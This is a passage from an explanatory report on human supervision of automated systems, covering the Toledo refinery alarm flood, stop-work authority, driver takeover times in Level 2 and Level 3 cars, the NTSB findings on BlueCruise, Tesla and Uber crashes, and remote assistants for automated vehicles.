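| 6:10 p.m. | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounds |
| About 6:17 p.m. | A board operator radios workers outside, who start draining the drum |
| 6:20 p.m. | Black smoke from a furnace shows that liquid has reached the burners |
| 6:27 p.m. | The refinery coordinator, who is in charge of the control room, calls for the refinery to shut down |
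| 6:46 p.m. | Naphtha vapour ignites outside |

The operators opened the valve because the line to storage was already fully open, and an overfilled drum could send liquid into a compressor, which would trip and shut down another unit. One of them told CSB he thought the gas plant could hold the extra naphtha even though the plant was out of service. They had no clear instructions for a high level in that drum, so they improvised.

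They then had poor information about the result. The gauges on the fuel gas drum measured only its bottom six feet. One was calibrated for the heavier mixture of water and amine, a gas-cleaning chemical, that sometimes collected there. With lighter naphtha in the drum, that gauge stuck at about 67% and never reached its second alarm. When workers later opened a valve at the gauge, its reading fell to zero, as if the drum were emptying. CSB thinks the two men who died may have believed that the drum contained the amine mixture, which does not burn, as other workers who had helped drain it did.

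Draining could not solve the problem safely, because the closed drain to the flare could remove an estimated 9,800 barrels a day while naphtha was flowing to the gas plant at more than 18,700. Someone had to close the valve. The board operators could have closed it from the console, where they had opened it half an hour earlier, but they did not connect the open valve with the liquid in the fuel gas drum.

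The alarms probably did the most harm by denying operators the few uninterrupted minutes they needed to ask where the liquid was coming from. From 5:41 until after the fire, at least 48 alarms arrived every ten minutes. An earlier radio call alone would have started the draining sooner, but to stop the flow an operator had to ask about its source.

### Permission to stop

Some of the Toledo refinery's operating procedures gave every qualified unit operator "full authority" to act in unsafe conditions, including by shutting the unit down. Another procedure gave all employees and contractors the right and the responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operators told the CSB that they felt able to use this authority, and some had done so before.

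That morning, an outside operator had watched a relief valve shake its piping violently. He warned over the radio that the pipe could not take much more and that somebody needed to make a decision, then asked for approval to close off the valve: "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in." It was reasonable to ask, because closing off a relief valve removes a safeguard. Under the procedures, though, a qualified operator could apparently have shut the unit down without anyone's approval. The pipe broke about 25 minutes later, and the emergency shutdown came too late to prevent the leak.

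In the afternoon, operations managers and process engineers met to discuss the crude tower and decided that neither a shutdown nor hot circulation was necessary. Their notes included an instruction to steady the tower by lowering the furnace temperature. CSB understood that nobody passed this on to the night shift. Instead, a night operator was told at handover to restore the tower's cooling flows. Anyone who shut the unit down that evening would have gone against a decision managers had made hours earlier. CSB notes that stop-work authority often requires one employee to disagree with a group in a stressful situation.

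One board operator had the authority to stop but saw no need to, because he thought he was dealing with a "normal upset" that the crew could get under control. The refinery coordinator found the decision to shut down "very easy" once he heard about the furnaces. By the time the evidence was clear, liquid had already filled the fuel gas system. Fear of a reprimand does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The case differs from the double bind, in which workers know what to do but are not free to do it.

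The CSB counted the failure to stop among the contributing causes. It concluded that a shutdown or hot circulation would probably have allowed the crew to cope with the alarms and find the open valve. It recommended a clearer policy with regular training, and wanted employees to understand that they are *expected* to stop work, especially during an alarm flood. But it called stop-work authority a last resort that is prone to failure and no substitute for automatic protection.

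According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44*, the refinery's new owner has since worked with union representatives to write a stop-work procedure and has trained employees and contractors to use it. The procedure gives examples of when to consider stopping work, including abnormal situations. The owner also told the board that it now reviews alarm floods daily and has adopted EEMUA's guidance on alarms after an upset.

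Another change that may matter more is the procedure the owner wrote after the fire for the loss of cooling flows in the crude tower. It requires operators to shut the tower down or put it into circulation under specified conditions, including excessive pressure. CSB calculated that following this rule would have stopped the tower before noon on the day of the fire. With a fixed limit, operators can answer Rasmussen and Goodstein's first question, whether to move to a safer state, before anyone has found the cause. They also do not have to argue for a shutdown.

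Such a rule will sometimes stop a tower that the crew would have brought under control, and shutting down and restarting a refinery unit creates hazards of its own. The company chose the limits knowing how the accident ended. How good they are depends on how often they cause unnecessary shutdowns in future, which the accident can't show.

### Causes other than the alarms

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disaster research to argue that accidents come from a combination of causes and may have no single root cause. It adds that people often knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. All three accidents fit this description, and in each, some of the other causes could have produced the accident even with far fewer alarms.

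The most important of these at Toledo was the lack of an automatic safeguard against overflow. CSB found that a 2016 design review may have removed a planned interlock, an automatic device that would have closed the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. A working interlock would have prevented the overflow even if the crew had missed every alarm.

Staffing and training also contributed. The regular night operator had worked alone at the board for less than a month. A colleague with six years' experience had come in to help, so the crew had more people than usual. The refinery had no simulator for the crude unit, and operators learned to handle upsets during real ones. In 2023 the US workplace safety regulator warned BP that rotating operators through several jobs, as the refinery did, could reduce their expertise on each unit.

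The role of production pressure is harder to assess. CSB did not list it among the contributing causes. The refinery kept the crude tower running after losing most of the outlets for its naphtha, and the board operators wanted to avoid tripping a compressor. Both choices kept production going, but the people who made them may have thought the situation was manageable, as the remark about a normal upset suggests. It is similarly unclear whether production pressure was behind the attempts to keep the unit running at Milford Haven.

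Faulty information contributed to all three accidents. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, the control room indicated the wrong position for a critical valve, and at Toledo, a gauge gave a false level. Fewer alarms would not have corrected these errors, but the operators would have had more time to compare instruments. The Health and Safety Executive also blamed inadequate maintenance at Milford Haven and a change to the plant whose possible consequences nobody had assessed.

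A high alarm rate is also partly a symptom of a severe upset, which disturbs more equipment and so triggers more alarms. Such an upset is more likely to end in an accident even if the alarms do no harm, so a high count before an explosion is weak evidence that the alarms contributed to it. The seven-minute delay at Toledo is better evidence because it connects the alarms to a particular late response, though CSB claimed only that fewer alarms might have helped.

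### The floods that ended safely

Investigators study upsets that ended in disaster. Operators also bring many upsets under control, but most of these are not publicly reported. An account based only on accidents will make operators look less capable than they are and alarm floods look more dangerous than they are.

In July 2022, while the Toledo refinery was starting up after a long outage, 13% of ten-minute periods had more than ten alarms. This adds up to nearly 100 hours of alarm flood in one month, two months before the fatal fire. The crews got through those hours without a comparable disaster, though the CSB warned that start-ups distort the figures.

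Operators at the refinery had dealt with the same overflow before. In November 2019, after a loss of steam pressure across the refinery, a board operator responded to a high level in the same drum by opening the same valve. Naphtha overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas drum, but the operators worked out where it was coming from and closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The company investigated but added no automatic safeguard, and the CSB found that it did not effectively tell board operators what had happened.

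Three Mile Island had a similar forerunner. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open, and they isolated it. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which gave them a larger margin for error. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

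Successes like these do not show that such systems are safe. In both cases a crew recovered from a problem that another crew later failed to control, and people outside the control room had the chance to learn from the first incident. Researchers would need to compare alarm floods that ended well with floods that ended badly, accounting for how severe each upset was, to find out how much the floods reduce operators' ability to act.

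### Whether AI support reduces the load

When operators have too many alarms to interpret, a program could help by grouping the alarms that come from one fault, suggesting a cause and recommending a response. Whether this reduces the operators' work depends on how often the program is right and how long its advice takes to check.

The operator described earlier, who receives 20 alarms in ten minutes and needs one minute for each, could use an AI program that offers one explanation for the whole group. If she can check the explanation in four minutes, she saves 16 minutes when it is right. When it is wrong, she loses four minutes and still has all 20 alarms to assess. If the program is right 80% of the time, she needs an average of 8 minutes for every ten and can keep up. At 70% she needs all ten, and at 60% she needs 12 and falls behind, though far more slowly than without help.

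A program's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it performs in a serious upset. It will probably do best on common faults, which experienced operators already recognise, and worst on unfamiliar combinations such as the one at Toledo. A program that gets its data only from the plant's instruments also cannot easily detect when one of them is wrong. Given the false valve position at Milford Haven, it might have produced a confident but mistaken explanation.

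The operator could save time by accepting the explanation without checking it, but she would have no better idea of what was happening in the plant.

The experiments that Wickens and colleagues combined and Jamieson and Skraaning's study of nuclear crews gave mixed findings on automation and workload. These findings do not settle the question, because neither source was designed to test advice during an alarm flood, when advice is hardest to check.

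In 1987, Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted designers to stop trying to plan every response in advance and instead give operators the designers' own models of the plant. Operators usually receive plenty of information about how equipment works but little about why designers made particular choices, such as why they included an interlock. Operators need those reasons most when deciding whether to override a protective system. Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested that an expert system could supply the reasons.

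They also observed that the form of a message affects who has authority and responsibility. A computer can present neutral facts, give advice, or issue what amount to orders. If the message is "The gas plant tower is receiving more liquid than it is releasing", the operator knows where to look and still decides what to do. "Close the naphtha valve" is quicker to follow, but she cannot judge whether it is right without the information in the first message. At Toledo, either message could have prevented the fire if it had arrived by six o'clock and the operators had noticed it among the other alarms.

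## Drivers who must take over from the car

At Toledo, more than an hour passed between the opening of the naphtha valve and the fire. A driver who has to take over from a car has only seconds, and at Level 2 may also have to notice the problem without a warning from the car.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps, and they differ depending on whether the car asks for help.

| Step | Level 3, after a takeover request | Level 2, when the car misses a hazard |
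|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hear or see the request | Spot the hazard unaided |
| Look | Turn from a book or screen to the road and mirrors | Should already be watching the road |
| Understand | Work out why the car asked, and where other vehicles are | Work out what the hazard is, and whether the car has detected it too |
| Choose | Brake, change lane or carry on | The same, or leave it to the car |
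| Act | Brake or steer | Brake or steer, overriding the car |
| Stabilise | Settle the car at a safe speed and position | The same |

The steps can overlap. A driver may grip the wheel while still looking for the reason for the request, and an observer who sees hands on the wheel could easily think the driver is in control.

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others say it starts with the first deliberate steering or braking, which they usually define as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal more than 10% down. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the later point.

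Returning to the wheel is probably close to a reflex. Studies by Zeeb and colleagues and by Yoon and Ji found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one situation to another. If drivers had to understand the road first, complicated situations would delay them. Deliberate responses, however, do depend on the situation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.6 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

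A driver who steers deliberately may not yet understand the situation. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers seven seconds to take over. The drivers made their first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by two degrees, after 2.9 seconds on average, but their situation awareness was low.

### Seconds and metres

At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres every second.

| Speed | Distance in 3 seconds | Distance in 7 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds |
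|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 79 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 233 m | 333 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m |

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of takeover times. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 520 cases, in which the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, the average driver would travel 91 metres before responding, and the slowest group would travel 660 metres.

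Drivers have taken over faster in real cars than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues reported 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from those data. The difference may come from what the drivers were doing, since someone watching the road during a test will respond sooner than someone reading. The shorter figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the owner of a Level 3 car would take over.

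Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, gave its driver ten seconds to respond, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). In December 2021 it became the first system to meet UN Regulation 157, which sets the international requirements for Level 3. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. The driver's margin is smaller than that comparison suggests, because takeover time ends when the driver first does something, and the driver still has to finish braking or changing lane. The average is also a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash.

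### Why the average is a poor target

If a car travelling at 120 km/h requests a takeover seven seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, it is 233 metres away. If it holds its speed until the driver brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it then needs 69 metres to stop.

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds | 143 m | Stops with 74 m to spare |
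| 4 seconds | 100 m | Stops with 31 m to spare |
| 5 seconds | 67 m | Hits the obstacle at about 24 km/h |
| 6 seconds | 33 m | Hits the obstacle at about 87 km/h |

A driver with the average response time stops comfortably, and a quicker response only leaves more room. A driver who responds in five seconds has a minor collision, while one who takes six has a crash that could kill. The number of deaths therefore depends on how many drivers respond slowly and hardly at all on the typical response time. Real systems may slow the car while they wait for the driver, which would make crashes less severe, but severity would still rise quickly beyond some response time.

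Drivers who are slow to take over are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, because takeover times are skewed. Many drivers respond in two or three seconds, but some take much longer. Li and colleagues (2018) tested older drivers who had been reading, and their takeover times averaged 4.3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.8. If those times followed a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, about 29% of the drivers would take more than five seconds, 8% more than seven, and 1% more than ten.

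That calculation is probably pessimistic for an emergency, because the drivers in this experiment had no urgent reason to hurry. But if a designer saw the average of 4.3 seconds and allowed seven, nearly three in ten of these drivers would have to respond faster than they did in the experiment.

No practical time budget is long enough for every driver, since a driver may be asleep or ill. A Level 3 car therefore has to stop safely by itself if nobody responds. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that Drive Pilot had backup steering, brakes and power supply, and some backup sensors, so it could keep control after a fault.

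### How much time to allow

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, which makes it difficult to set the time budget by measuring how long they need. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers responded in 2.1 seconds on average when they had five seconds, and in 2.9 seconds when they had seven. The quicker responses were not necessarily better, since studies have linked tight budgets to overreaction and poor control.

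Researchers have most often tested a time budget of seven seconds for drivers to take over. Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose recommended budgets range from five to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Those eight results show that the shorter budgets were too short, but not that the recommended budget was long enough.

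Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into takeover time and a *buffer*, the time left to complete the manoeuvre. In the ten experiments that reported takeover times, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. More than two-thirds of the time a driver needs may therefore come after the period that most experiments measure.

They also think a time budget can be too long, because a driver who sees an empty road and no reason for the request may dismiss it as a false alarm. They describe an inverted U, with the best results at mid-length budgets, but base this on a qualitative reading of studies that judged success in different ways. Wan and Wu tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, whereas the older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

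One proposal is an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver will need to take over on a particular road and adds a buffer. It could use cameras to check where the driver is looking. But the car most needs to identify the drivers who are slowest to take over, and errors about them would do the most harm. The car also can't give more notice than it has. It may know about a motorway exit several minutes ahead, but not about a ladder that has just fallen off a van.

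### When the car gives no signal

A car operating at Level 2 can drive straight at an obstacle while the dashboard looks normal, even when no part has broken. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes such a case in Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways.

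Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E did not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford designed it this way because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention this limit. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

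A driver would have trouble learning this from experience. BlueCruise counted a vehicle as stationary only if its sensors had never detected it moving, so it could still respond to a car ahead that braked to a halt at the end of a queue. A driver who had often seen this might well conclude that the system would brake for any stationary car.

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticise the definition of Level 2 because it requires the driver to determine when switching the automation off is "appropriate". They think drivers usually cannot know this, because much of what the system does is hidden from them. They compare the driver to a person whose teammate has all the instructions and may stop at any moment without saying so. The person must then finish the job and take all the blame if it goes wrong.

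### Intervening too early or too late

Even a driver who sees the hazard in good time has to guess whether the car will deal with it.

| | The car would have coped | The car would not have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver intervenes** | Needless intervention: the automation saves no effort, and sudden braking or steering may create a new hazard | The driver has a chance to prevent the crash |
| **Driver waits** | The journey continues, and the driver trusts the car a little more | Late intervention: the driver has used up some or all of the time budget |

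A driver at 120 km/h sees a stationary car far ahead. If the automation has detected it and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it will start braking 185 metres away. Until then, the driver's car behaves the same whether or not it has detected the obstacle. Hard braking has to begin at 69 metres. This leaves the driver 116 metres, or 3.5 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing down and to brake. If moving a foot to the brake and pressing it takes 1.5 seconds, the driver has two seconds to decide, and one glance at the navigation screen can take that long.

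Failing to intervene when the car has missed a hazard can do far more harm than braking needlessly. If a crash is a thousand times worse than needless braking, it makes sense to intervene whenever the chance that the car has missed the hazard is more than about one in a thousand. A driver who followed this rule would brake for almost every stopped vehicle, so he would have little use for the automation in traffic and would never learn which hazards the car could handle. Drivers who wait nearly always see the car handle the hazard, which encourages them to wait a little longer next time.

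There is some evidence that drivers wait for the automation to act. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) in which drivers detected a hazard but expected the automation to respond. Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* interprets the interviews as showing that these users relied on the system too much and intervened late partly because they could not see how it reached its decisions. Interviews cannot establish how often drivers delay.

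### San Antonio, February 2024

The NTSB's report covers two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise. Just before 10 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered. The collision killed the Honda's driver.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), a distance the Ford covered in 12 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had enough time to see that the Honda was stationary and start to avoid it. Another driver had just avoided it by changing lanes.

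However, the time available was somewhat less than twelve seconds. At night on a quiet road, a driver can tell that a vehicle ahead has stopped mainly because it looks bigger and bigger. From 400 metres away, the Honda would have taken about six seconds to double in apparent size, and only three more to double again. For roughly the first half of the approach, it would have looked much like a moving car in the distance.

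The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column monitored his eyes, and the car warned him twice that he had been looking away, 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked back and forth between the screen and the road. The NTSB gives two figures for his total time looking at the road, 0.4 seconds and about a second. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

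During those five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count. A driver could spend about 96% of the time looking at the screen without triggering a warning.

Such short glances are of little use for spotting something unexpected. NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed driving scenes, and when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, people driving by hand looked at a display inside the car and then met a hazard about two and a half seconds away. After looking at the display for less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in an average of 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. After looking at it for more than 1.6 seconds,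 they took two seconds to respond and collided more often.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda was a contributing factor. The driver had owned the car from new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles. He understood how BlueCruise worked and knew its limits, but he still didn't keep his eyes on the road.

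### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, shortly after 3 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota that had broken down. The drivers of both stationary cars died. According to the police, the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help.

The Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. On that bend, its driver could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds before reaching them. At the speed limit, she would have had almost eight. She may have had less time than that, because her view might have been blocked by a car in front, which swerved around the stopped cars at the last moment. The NTSB could not establish when that car moved out of the way. The Ford's sensors identified the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact.

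The monitoring camera recorded the driver's eyes as facing forwards for the final five seconds. A still image from the camera shows what looks like a phone in her hand, and the NTSB thinks she was probably looking at it. The system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in the same line of sight.

The driver's blood alcohol was an estimated 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. This makes the crash weaker evidence about supervision than the one in San Antonio, since she would have been dangerous in any car. But the NTSB named the poor integration of the car's speed assistance with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. The speed assistance could read the speed limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers who did use it could set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

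In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

### Two earlier Tesla crashes

The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver had used Tesla's Autopilot for 37 minutes of the journey, and the car detected force from his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB uses this to illustrate how far real use can depart from the manual. Steering-wheel force is a crude measure of attention, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel or daydream while holding it.

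In March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X, with Autopilot on, drifted into a damaged motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. According to *Opportunities and Challenges*, investigators attributed the crash both to gaps in the system's design and to his overreliance on it. Tesla argued that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, and that the car had warned him several times. Canellas and Haga reply that Tesla could have foreseen his inattention, because decades of research had predicted that people would fail at this kind of monitoring.

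Drifting is a different kind of silent failure from the one in San Antonio, where the car carried on as before and failed to brake. A car centred in a normal motorway lane has less than a metre to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at one metre per second, it will cross the line within a second, so even an attentive driver has very little time to correct it.

The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it investigated, though it had little information about how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise. If the NTSB is right, better instructions alone would probably not have prevented these crashes.

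### The retreat from Level 3

Drivers of Level 3 cars are at least entitled to a request to take over and some time to respond. But by late 2026, the two German manufacturers that pioneered these cars had stopped offering Level 3 driving in their updated flagship models.

| System | Where and when it worked | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | Motorways in good weather, behind another vehicle; up to 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | On sale from May 2022; absent from the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026 |
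| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, US | Approved motorways in California and Nevada by day; up to 40 mph (64 km/h) | Introduced in 2023; absent from the updated S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Approved stretches of German motorway in slow traffic; up to 60 km/h | Offered from 2024 to mid-2026 |

The companies gave mainly commercial reasons. Drive Pilot cost €6,000 to €9,000 extra, according to electrive, and worked only in a narrow range of conditions. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes-Benz blamed weak demand and high production costs. The company also had to certify the system state by state in the US, according to WardsAuto. According to S&P Global (2026), Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, and BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

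The difficulty of handing over control probably contributed indirectly to the retreat from Level 3. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* lists it among the reasons, along with the manufacturer's possible liability while the driver is looking away. A car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over has to drive safely during that time, in a situation it may already be unable to handle well. It travels 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so this is much easier in a traffic jam. Limiting the speed at which the systems could be used made them safer but less useful to customers.

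Level 3 may return. Mercedes-Benz said at the start of 2026 that it was working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, but Auto.cz found no date for it. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports instead that the company intends to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4 some time after 2030. Ford plans to launch in 2028 its first system that lets drivers look away from the road, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). BMW is also continuing development, and Post pointed to rapid progress in China.

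Meanwhile, both companies are promoting more capable Level 2 systems. BMW's allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h, more than twice the top speed of its Level 3 system. Drivers can use it for far more of their journey, but they must watch the road the whole time and may get no warning when something goes wrong.

### Whether driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes

Defenders of driver assistance reply that a few crashes prove little, because nobody investigates the crashes it prevents. After a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, Tesla said that attentive drivers who used Autopilot properly were safer than drivers without assistance. If this is true, such a feature could cause some deaths by failing without warning and still prevent more deaths than it causes.

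The evidence for automatic emergency braking is good. *Opportunities and Challenges* cites a 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino, which found that cars with emergency braking and collision warnings had about 50% fewer rear-end crashes and 56% fewer rear-end crashes that caused injuries. But emergency braking backs up a person who is already driving. No one has to supervise it, and a car can have it without steering itself.

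The evidence is much weaker for Level 2 as a whole. The NTSB describes a 2024 study by Cicchino for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The study compared cars that had Level 2 systems to the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates, and the institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The study covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so it cannot show how newer systems perform. It also did not prove that Level 2 systems cause harm.

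Crash reports cannot settle the question either, because a manufacturer that looks harder for crashes will appear to have more of them. Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to tell the US vehicle safety regulator about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of all reports, and Ford had reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes, and it learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum.

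Crashes also have to be compared with miles driven. Drivers mostly use these systems on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in towns, so a low crash rate with the system on may be due to the road rather than the system. A fair comparison would need complete crash records and the miles driven with the system on and off, on similar roads, in similar weather and by similar drivers. US rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the NTSB has asked the regulator to change this.

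## Safety operators and remote assistants of automated vehicles

Companies that test or run automated vehicles pay people to supervise them. Unlike the owner of a car with an automated driving feature, these employees have training, fixed shifts and a manager. But they too spend most of their time with vehicles that drive well, and some of them are allowed to do very little when a vehicle drives badly.

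### Three jobs and their limits

A *safety operator* sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle and can take over at any moment. An *on-board monitor* rides in the vehicle but does not drive it and, in the most restricted form of the job, can only stop it. A *remote assistant* works in an office and responds to queries from vehicles that may have nobody on board.

| Role | May do | May not do | Main limit on ability |
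|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | Steer, brake, accelerate or switch the automation off | No formal limit | Attention drifts during long stretches of uneventful driving |
| On-board monitor | Stop the vehicle and ask for help | Steer around a hazard or move a stopped vehicle | A stop may come too late or leave the vehicle in a bad place |
| Remote assistant | Answer a question, approve a plan or suggest a path | Steer, brake or accelerate | Sees the scene through cameras, and only after a request |

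In *remote driving*, unlike remote assistance, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) adds a third mode, remote monitoring, in which the person only watches. It notes that the modes overlap, because someone who is watching may have to start advising or driving at short notice.

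In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that Aurora's staff can only give its driverless trucks information or advice. The senator's office published the other companies' letters in the same file, and every company except Tesla ruled out remote driving. Tesla wrote that its staff may advise a car, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

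### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with a safety operator at the wheel. In the sequence below, the first and last steps and the moment when the operator looked up come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The other steps come from *Blind Spot*, an account of how the software behaved.

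| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detect Herzberg; the car is travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to swerve around her as if she were not moving |
| Just afterwards | The software identifies a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| About 0.2 | The car alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
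| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The software never correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it restarted its tracking of her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. When it finally detected the danger, it did not brake hard. Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, and the design relied on the operator to avoid a collision. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

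The operator was therefore solely responsible for emergency braking, and her first alert came more than five seconds after the sensors had detected the pedestrian. Stopping a car from 45 mph takes about 25 metres when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so she had to be braking hard by 1.3 seconds before impact. If moving her foot and pressing the pedal took 1.5 seconds, she had to decide to brake by 2.8 seconds before impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help, so she had to notice the hazard unaided, like the driver of a Level 2 car.

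The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator, whom Arizona later prosecuted, was not tired, impaired or inexperienced. She spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

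The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency among the contributing causes. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two. A second operator might have noticed that the first was using a phone. Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

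The operator had full authority and, at the start of the trip, the ability to use it. Uber could have expected that ability to decline, yet it had removed the colleague and the automatic braking, which would have mattered most when the operator became less able to act. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

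### Monitors in Tesla's robotaxis

In June 2025 Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in most of the cars as a safety monitor. Accounts differ on where the monitors sat. TechYes puts them in the front passenger seat, where they could not readily brake or steer, but Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel in two crashes that Tesla reported to the US vehicle safety regulator.

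Before both crashes, the monitor asked for help. In July 2025 a car had stopped at the side of the street and did not continue. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla's account, which Electrek reproduced, lists a minor injury. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Tesla's filing, lists property damage but no injuries.

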